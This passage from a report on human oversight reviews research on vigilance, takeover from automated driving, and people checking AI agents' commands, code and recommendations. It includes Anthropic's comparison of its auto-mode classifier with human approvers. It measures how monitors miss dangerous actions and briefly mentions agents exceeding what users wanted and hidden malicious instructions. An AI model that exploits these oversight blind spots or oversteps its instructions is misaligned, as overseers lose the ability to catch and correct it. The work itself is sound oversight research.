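The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it with measures such as slowing responses and pairing searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A related idea is to add known cases to a person's work, as airports do when they show screeners images of fake weapons. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity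 over having two people read each scan. Adding known errors to an overseer's work can therefore measure their performance without necessarily improving it.

### One correct rejection in 57

Even if an overseer's performance never declines, most of her rejections can be wrong when errors are rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 is faulty, and she catches 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. In 100,000 outputs, 100 are faulty and she rejects 90 of them. The other 99,900 are sound, and she rejects 4,995 of those. Of her 5,085 rejections, only 90 are correct, or about one in 57.

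If the engineer works at these rates and reviews 480 commands a day, she wrongly refuses about 24 a day and correctly refuses about one every two days. Most feedback from her colleagues will be complaints about delays. This gives her reason to doubt her judgement and gives her manager reason to ask her to refuse fewer commands.

Suppose she responds by raising her threshold until she wrongly refuses only 0.5% of harmless commands. If her sensitivity stays the same, about one refusal in nine is now correct, and colleagues will take her refusals more seriously. But she now misses 36% of harmful commands instead of 10%. An employer that tracked only the share of correct refusals would record a large improvement and overlook the additional misses.

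Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. With her original threshold, the engineer makes the right decision on 95% of commands, but she would be right on 99.9% if she approved everything without looking.

Her original threshold may still be the better one. If a wrong refusal takes up five minutes of a colleague's time, the company loses about four and a half hours to wrong refusals for each harmful command she catches. That is worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a customer database, but not if it would have misnamed a file. The developer should settle this trade-off before the test and explain it to overseers, so that they expect most refusals to be wrong. It can also reduce the time lost to each wrong refusal, for example by sending refused commands for a quick second check instead of cancelling them.

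### Complacency under reliable automation

A person who oversees automation also has to decide how much checking it needs. Human factors researchers call it complacency when people monitor automation less closely than they should because it usually works.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch an automated system's failures in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability caught far fewer of the automation's failures than the others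 did. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures whether reliability was constant or alternating.

Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) later compared different levels of reliability and found that people monitored less well as reliability increased. The low-prevalence effect could explain part of this, because more reliable automation fails less often. Complacency also involves other tasks competing for attention. The engineer has prompts to answer and messages to read, and looking away from an agent that has worked perfectly all week seems a sensible way to find the time.

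An improvement in the AI system can thus make its overseer worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a new version makes 10 harmful mistakes a month instead of 100, and the engineer's detection rate falls from 90% to 60%. The number of mistakes that get past her still falls, from 10 to 4. But if her detection rate falls to zero, all 10 get past her, the same number as before. The company can't tell which of these will happen from a detection rate measured with the old version.

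### Are real jobs different?

Critics object that watching a pointer on a blank clock face is duller than almost any job, so laboratory tasks exaggerate how much detection declines during a watch. Teichner's review of 37 studies gives them some support. When the signal didn't move, the decline was small and ended after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger declines with moving signals partly to tired eyes. He also complained that participants had too little practice and that researchers seldom measured how well participants could detect the signal when fresh.

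In the 1960s Jack Adams and colleagues ran watches of up to three hours with complex displays that resembled semi-automatic military systems. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports little or no decline in performance over time in experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, though people still missed many of them. Complex displays don't always prevent a decline, however. In another experiment, participants who watched three displays at once began to do worse from the first signal.

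The strongest evidence against a large drop in attention during real work comes from English breast screening, where two people read each mammogram. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with about 1.2 million women. In one group, both readers went through a batch in the same order, so any lapses late in the batch would tend to affect the same women. In the other group, the readers used different orders. If attention faded badly, the second group should have found more cancers, but the detection rates were almost identical, at 0.87% and 0.88%. These readers were skilled and, unlike someone watching a live log, could set their own pace.

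The missed submarines that led to Mackworth's research, and later reports from modern workplaces, are evidence on the other side. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists air traffic control, nuclear plant operation, security camera monitoring and baggage screening among the settings where a decrement occurs. The list doesn't show how large the decrement is, which matters more to a developer than whether one exists.

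Among working professionals, there is better evidence for the low-prevalence effect than for a large vigilance decrement. A developer can't use either result to calculate how much to subtract from the detection rate in a short trial. Working through an approval queue at one's own pace resembles reading mammograms, while monitoring a live log as it scrolls past resembles watching radar, so the same engineer could perform well in one role and badly in the other.

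### Session length and error rates in a test

A test of an oversight role should therefore last as long as a real session, including its usual breaks and other duties. Seeded errors should appear throughout, and different overseers should see the same errors at different times, so that missing a hard error late in the session isn't mistaken for a decline in attention. Teichner warned that averages over 10 to 30 minutes can hide the steepest part of the decline. One overseer won't see enough errors to divide the results into shorter periods, but the developer can pool results from many overseers. The test should also measure how well overseers catch the same kinds of error when they are fresh and know that errors are coming.

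A realistic error rate is harder to arrange. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and the engineer reviews 480 a day, the developer would need about 42 working days of testing to see her respond to 20 harmful commands. If one in ten were harmful, the test would take less than half a day, but she would learn to expect harmful commands and probably catch a larger share of them than she would at work.

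One compromise is to spread the testing across many overseers and use several error rates, such as 10%, 2% and 0.5%, without telling anyone which applies. If detection falls steadily as errors become rarer, the developer should assume it will be lower still at one in 1,000. The size of this further drop is uncertain, because Caruso and colleagues found few studies with targets in fewer than 1% of cases. The test should also give overseers only the feedback they will get on the job, since telling them after every command whether they were right could change the threshold the developer is trying to measure.

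## Experiments on taking over from automated driving

In the watch experiments, people had to pay attention the whole time. In many oversight roles, the person may do other things until the system signals that it needs help, and most of what researchers know about calling someone back to a task comes from driving. Engineers grade car automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take control when the car signals them to.

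Before carmakers can sell a car that relies on the driver to take over from automation, they have to know how long the driver needs to do so. This is unusually easy to study because a simulator can stage a crash without hurting anyone, and sensors on the pedals and steering wheel record the driver's response to a fraction of a second.

### A standard experiment

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies, most of which follow a similar plan. A volunteer practises for a few minutes, including switching the automation on and off. Then the car drives itself while she plays a game or answers e-mails. Some researchers reward high scores so that she concentrates on the game.

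Suppose a driver is using a tablet while her car drives itself, and two crashed vehicles block her lane. An alarm, called the takeover request, sounds seven seconds before her car would hit them. In that time she has to put down the tablet, look up, work out whether the next lane is free, and brake or steer. The researchers record how quickly she responds and how well, for example how close she comes to a collision.

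All 36 studies measured how quickly drivers responded, but only nine reported time to collision (the time left before impact if nothing changes) and only eight reported how many drivers crashed. Researchers therefore know much more about how fast people take over than about whether they do it safely.

### When the clock stops

Takeover time is the time from a request to take control until the person's first deliberate control action. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, researchers usually define that action as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. Other researchers measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button to switch to manual driving.

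Suppose a volunteer grips the wheel after 1.3 seconds, turns it after 2.8 and reaches the free lane after 6. Her takeover time is either 1.3 or 2.8 seconds, depending on whether the study times the grip or the turn, and neither figure measures how long she took to get out of danger. The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time people need to get physically ready hardly varies between situations, so a study that timed only how quickly people put their hands on the wheel could miss a delay caused by heavy traffic.

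Researchers also start timing drivers' responses at different points. When the car doesn't ask the driver to take over, they start when the danger becomes visible. In one experiment, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, so drivers could respond before the alarm sounded.

### What makes people faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, people who only had to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. The overall average depends on which situations researchers chose to test, so it is a poor estimate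 for any particular situation.

Comparisons within the same study are more informative, because they change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower* |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s slower* |
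| Looking at a hands-free task | 0.29 s slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster* |
| Getting a request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound or vibration, instead of visual only | 1.41 s faster* |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat first, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. A very fast takeover may mean only that the driver was about to crash. The distinction between how fast drivers can and want to respond may also explain why the researchers found no consistent effect of age, although reactions generally slow as people get older.

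The practice effect is a concern for anyone designing a test, because drivers take over a full second faster on their second attempt than on their first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition. Many published times therefore describe drivers who had just practiced, whereas a car owner might go weeks without a request before getting one.

### Simulators and real cars

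Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. A larger set of real-car times comes from California, which requires companies testing automated vehicles to report disengagements each year. A disengagement occurs when the automation switches off or the driver takes over. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) also draws on these reports. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and others of 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis.

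One possible reason is that people respond more slowly in simulators, where nobody can get hurt and they may feel less urgency. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, cites an on-road experiment that also found faster responses than in simulators. But in the meta-analysis, takeover times in basic simulators did not differ reliably from those in the most realistic ones, so a lack of realism probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

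The manufacturers' drivers were also professionals whose job was to watch for trouble, while many simulator participants were playing games. The manufacturers reported their own times, and the nearly fourfold range among them may partly reflect differences in how they recorded those times. The 1.14 seconds is best read as the response time of an alert professional who expects the system to fail, like the experienced engineer in the quiet-morning trial.

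### The slowest drivers

Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking far longer. Liang and colleagues warn that a car designed around the average may give those few too little time. In one of the experiments they list, younger drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If those times followed a lognormal distribution, about 5% of the drivers would need more than 7.0 seconds and 1% would need more than 9.6.

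Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, almost twice that average. On these figures, one driver in twenty would still not have touched the controls when the car reached the obstacle. The drivers in the experiment were not in an urgent situation, and might have responded faster in one. But Zhang and colleagues point out that studies leave drivers who never respond out of the average, which makes people look faster than they are.

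Takeover times vary even more when the takeover isn't urgent. Eriksson and Stanton studied routine handovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) and found that drivers with a second task responded more slowly and less consistently. EE World reports that times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

Liang and colleagues compared ten experiments that recommended a time limit to estimate how much time drivers need beyond the takeover itself. Drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended limits left another 6.00 seconds. Unlike the margin in the nuclear experts' doubling rule, those six seconds aren't all spare time, because takeover time is measured only up to the first movement of the wheel or pedal, and drivers still have to brake or change lanes.

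The recommended limits ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different situations and disagreed about what counts as a good takeover. Researchers in one study judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit fits everyone, and propose that the car predict how long a given driver will need in a given situation and add a margin. Some inputs, such as traffic and whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, are readily available, but methods that rely on eye movements or heart rate are less mature.

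One theory is that extra time helps drivers only up to a point. In this theory, takeovers first become safer and calmer as the available time grows. Beyond some point, safety stops improving, the handover becomes inefficient, and drivers may ignore an early request as a false alarm. There is good evidence for the initial improvement. The later decline is less certain, because it depends largely on comfort and efficiency, and nobody has yet measured the effect across the whole range of times. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A developer shouldn't shorten a warning because of this theory, but it should check whether overseers start ignoring requests that come long before they need to act.

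### Control without understanding

Drivers can start steering before they know what is happening. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took over in less than three seconds but understood the situation poorly even with seven seconds available. The meta-analysis mentions several studies in which people responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard.

Drivers regain awareness much more slowly than control. According to an on-road study cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, drivers' visual attention to the road takes at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving, more than five times the average takeover time. Visual attention is also only an indirect measure of awareness, because a person can look at the road without understanding it.

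Researchers therefore also measure how well people drive after a takeover. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulator experiment that recorded how far 40 drivers drifted from the centre of their lane and compared their path through an S-shaped bend with their normal driving. A single measure can mislead here too, because a driver may stay well clear of an obstacle only by braking violently. Liang and colleagues recommend combining several measures for this reason.

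Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied what people want to know when they are asked to take over from an automated car. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a car and operated what they experienced as an automated system, while a hidden person drove through Dutch traffic jams. The assessors described their thoughts aloud. When a request came, they wanted to assess the surroundings immediately and understand the reason for the request. They also kept watching the traffic when they were free to look away. This was a small group of experts on a short drive, and having to talk about the drive probably helped keep their attention on it. Ordinary owners who have used such a system on many commutes may behave quite differently.

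### Failures without a warning

A car can request a takeover only if it detects a situation it can't handle. Soares and colleagues distinguish known limits from malfunctions. Faded lane markings are a known limit, so designers can program the car to request a takeover when it encounters them. A malfunction, such as an unforeseen software error, may produce no request.

In direct comparisons, drivers took over about 0.6 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one. Across all the studies, however, groups without a request were faster, averaging 2.40 seconds against 2.75. This is probably because most experiments without a request involved Level 2 cars, whose drivers had to watch the road anyway, so the averages do not show that people manage well without a warning.

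These averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and failing to respond is a particular risk when the car gives no warning. In 2018, for example, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away. A test of silent failures should first report how many people noticed, and then how quickly they responded.

### If nobody responds

International rules for Level 3 cars allow for the fact that some drivers will not respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that separate the two directions of traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

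The regulation requires the car to request a takeover early enough for a safe handover, but doesn't specify how many seconds that is. The car must keep driving in the meantime and make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but may start immediately if it has a severe failure.

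When an event such as a motorway exit is known in advance, the car must be able to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The car must therefore request a takeover about 19 seconds and 520 metres ahead, unless it slows down earlier.

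Several other requirements reduce the car's dependence on the driver:

- If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.
- It must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt.
- It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds.
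- When it makes a request, it must turn off whatever the driver was doing on the car's own screens.

Ten seconds would not have been enough for some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment to take over. The regulation can allow for this because the manufacturer has to show that the car can stop without the driver. Stopping still carries some risk, since the car may stop in a motorway lane.

On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules separate systems that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. A system that needs one must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe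 state if nobody responds. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the requirement for clear guidance to users, but cautions that a car's technical ability does not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely.

### From drivers to overseers of AI agents

Suppose one of the engineer's agents has spent two hours moving customer records to a new database. Two of its checks give conflicting results, so it stops and sends her a request to take over. Drivers who look up can see most of what they need, because the lanes, the obstacle and the other cars are in front of them, but the engineer sees only the request and a log of 300 commands. The mistake may be in the fortieth command, and everything since may depend on it. She has to reconstruct what the agent changed, whether each change worked and what it was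 about to do next.

The times from driving research therefore don't apply to her. She might open the request within three seconds but need twenty minutes to understand the problem. For each handover, the developer should measure at least three intervals: how long until she first responds, until she can correctly explain what the agent has done, and until a correct intervention takes effect. The developer can check her explanation by asking a few questions with known answers, such as which records the agent has already moved.

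The lessons about measurement do carry over to AI oversight. Some handovers will take far longer than average, so the developer should report how many succeed before the deadline and high percentiles of handover time, such as the 95th. It should count handovers in which nobody responds as failures. For example, a developer might run 40 trials in which engineers have five minutes to intervene. The engineers succeed in 32, taking 110 seconds on average. In five they make the right decision too late, and in three they never open the request. One handover in five has failed, even though the 110-second average suggests that engineers have plenty of time.

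The developer should report each engineer's first handover separately, because later ones benefit from practice. The tests should use the real deadline, since people tend to take longer when they have more time. They should also include requests that arrive while the engineer is busy with something else, both with and without an alert sound.

A safe fallback matters as much for an agent as for a car. The agent can pause until somebody answers in many tasks, but pausing halfway through a database move could lock customers out of their accounts. The developer has to decide which state is safe for each kind of task. In a database move, the agent might finish the current batch, undo it, or switch customers back to the old database. The developer should then run the handover with nobody at the desk and check that the system reaches the safe state. The fallback shouldn't depend on the agent's judgement,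 because the agent may be what has failed.

The agent could also write a summary for the engineer, which might save her from reading all 300 commands. But if the agent has misunderstood its task, the summary may contain the same misunderstanding. The developer should therefore compare handovers with and without a summary, and plant errors in some summaries to see whether engineers check them against the log.

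## Experiments in which people check AI decisions and AI agents

When the engineer approves an agent's commands or reviews its finished work, nearly everything she sees is sound, and nothing alerts her to the problems as a request to take over would. Researchers can plant problems and measure how many of them people catch. They have recently begun to do this with AI agents, and have done it for longer with systems that advise doctors, caseworkers and recruiters.

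### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users for permission before it ran commands. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most of its plans to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this automated check with human approval.

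A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

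The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. With five agents that each send 12 prompts an hour, the engineer would reach her fiftieth prompt in 50 minutes.

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the automated check disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

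| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that adds a human approver behind an automated check may therefore gain very little. A person might do better if shown only the commands that the check marked as doubtful, because she would have fewer to read and more reason to read them. The experiment did not include that arrangement.

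### How much weight the result can bear

The design avoids several weaknesses of simpler trials because dangerous commands were rare, nobody warned the testers about them, and people and software judged the same commands. With more than a thousand testers, chance would move the human detection rate by only about two percentage points either way.

The most serious objection is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone paid to complete a session in an artificial environment may reasonably assume that a deleted file there doesn't matter, while an engineer whose customers would lose data has more reason to read the command.

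Anthropic calls the testers professional but does not report their experience, or how many would have recognised the command as dangerous if they had read it carefully. A second group that knew a dangerous command was coming would have helped to separate ignorance from inattention. The fall from 17% early in the session to 5% late in the session suggests that inattention played a part, since people don't forget what a destructive command looks like within one session. But each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people. If the vendor did not choose the command's position at random, the late group may have contained more testers who click through prompts quickly.

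Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and the result supports a change that lets customers run its agent for longer without interruption. The automated check may do worse on other commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and says auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In the August article, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

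In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds it easy to believe that people stop reading prompts. He notes that the automated check still misses 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

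These objections make 13.6% a poor estimate for engineers who guard their own systems. They weaken the comparison with the automated check less, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match it.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many click without reading. Consistent with this, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

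An approval rate can't show whether people are reading, however. Suppose a user is asked to approve 1,000 commands and should refuse 30 of them. If she judges every command correctly, she approves 97%. If she reads none of them and refuses 30 at random, she also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the 30 bad commands on average. Her employer could tell these two cases apart only by knowing which commands were bad.

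Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't agree to everything. They may read plans more carefully than prompts, because plans arrive less often and concern what the user wants. But users also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may dislike the approach or have thought of something to add, whereas most individual commands are routine. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore reflects differences in both attention and how often refusal is the right answer.

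Anthropic tried to measure harm more directly by having a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

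### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues studied how people review an agent's finished code, which is slower work than deciding on one command at a permission prompt. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks in which an agent wrote a function to given requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The function had to pass automatic checks, but participants were warned that these covered only basic functionality.

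Of the six tasks, two had correct agent code, two had code with a fault that made the checks fail, and two had code with a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 attempts with usable results.

In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. If an employer had ordered a second review only when confidence was 3 or lower, it would have re-examined nine of the 43 faulty functions. Confidence was barely higher when participants had fixed the defect.

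Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether participants resolved the defect than their confidence or bodily signals. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have revealed the defects.

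The researchers also traced where each review failed. In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and subtract their refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
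| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after this kind of check | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Reviews failed most often because participants checked something irrelevant. Many reran an example or asked the agent to look over its own work. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not realise what it meant. An employer who measured oversight by counting tests run or questions asked would have recorded a lot of it even in reviews that failed.

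Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a developer shouldn't assume that heavy users of an agent are good at checking it.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Participants did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. The result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to base a schedule of warnings on.

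Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had actually worked, and detection then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain part of the rise. One participant said the feedback made him suspect a trap, a suspicion people rarely have in ordinary work.

### When the agent's process looks reasonable

Agents also do research on the web, where the overseer has no tests to run. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 participants, with an agent that operates a web browser.

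One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. All of them could read the agent's written record of its steps, but participants found it long and repetitive.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a summary with citations linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

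Participants' reasons for their decisions partly explain the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the work sensibly. But an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong price. A display that emphasises the sequence of steps gives the overseer good reasons to trust an answer but not the information she needs to check it.

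In the last study, a new interface that made requirements and assumptions explicit helped people find errors faster. It did not meaningfully change their overall accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A developer who tested the interface only for speed and user confidence would have counted the faster detection and the higher confidence as improvements.

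### Automation bias in medical decisions

Automated decision systems usually give the overseer a recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a ranking, and leave the final decision to her. The main worry is automation bias, which leads people to discount information that contradicts the system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The bias can cause omission errors, such as when a doctor overlooks a tumour because the software did not flag it, and commission errors, such as when she accepts the software's wrong diagnosis.

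*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on commission errors in breast screening. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
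|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, so a real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent such errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those randomly assigned to receive advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that trained physicians were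 still vulnerable.

### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI system. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that a particular genetic test needs. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been correct alone switched to an incorrect estimate after seeing an incorrect one from the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time.

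The 7% is less reassuring than it may look beside the mammography results, because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. If the AI had been wrong in a fifth of cases, for example, the same reversals would amount to 35% of its errors. However, some experts might have changed their answers without any AI, because ordinary inconsistency can move an estimate across the threshold, such as from 26% one week to 24% two weeks later.

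Rosbach and colleagues cite two other studies of time pressure, one in which people relied more on automation when they had to hurry and one in which they relied on it less. A developer therefore can't assume that a rushed overseer will approve more recommendations, because she might also reject those she has no time to understand. Neither result shows what happens under a heavy caseload that lasts all day. The falling detection rate in Anthropic's long sessions is more relevant evidence for that.

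### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 answered without AI help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

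| Suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots raised caseworkers' average accuracy, but a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers found easiest on their own. An agency that looked only at the average would conclude that a poor chatbot was helping, and would miss that some clients got wrong answers that an unaided caseworker would have avoided.

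With the best chatbots, caseworkers had the opposite problem of relying too little on the advice. On the hardest questions, they scored 22% alone and 65% when every suggestion was correct, so they still got more than a third wrong with the right answer in front of them. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau". These caseworkers needed a way to distinguish good suggestions from bad ones, because telling them to be more sceptical could make them reject even more good advice.

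Participants had few ways to do that, because the researchers asked them not to use search engines or other tools. A caseworker at work can look up the rule. The researchers also kept the 37% of participants who failed an attention check, arguing that divided attention is part of the job. The results for this group pointed in the same direction as those for the other participants.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If approving a benefit decision takes one click and overriding it requires a written explanation, reviewers will probably approve some wrong decisions simply because overriding them takes more work. A trial with a simplified screen that makes both choices equally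 easy would not detect this effect.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

Errors in recruitment are harder to plant because a biased recommendation can look reasonable in each individual case. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a University of Washington team addressed this by making four of five applicants equally qualified and using their names and affiliations to signal their race. Participants chose three of the five to interview. They made one set of choices without AI and others with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

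*BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI advice, but chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when the advice was biased. The candidates were equally qualified, so no single choice was wrong. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up many choices, so a participant who looked at one set of five applicants had little chance of noticing it.

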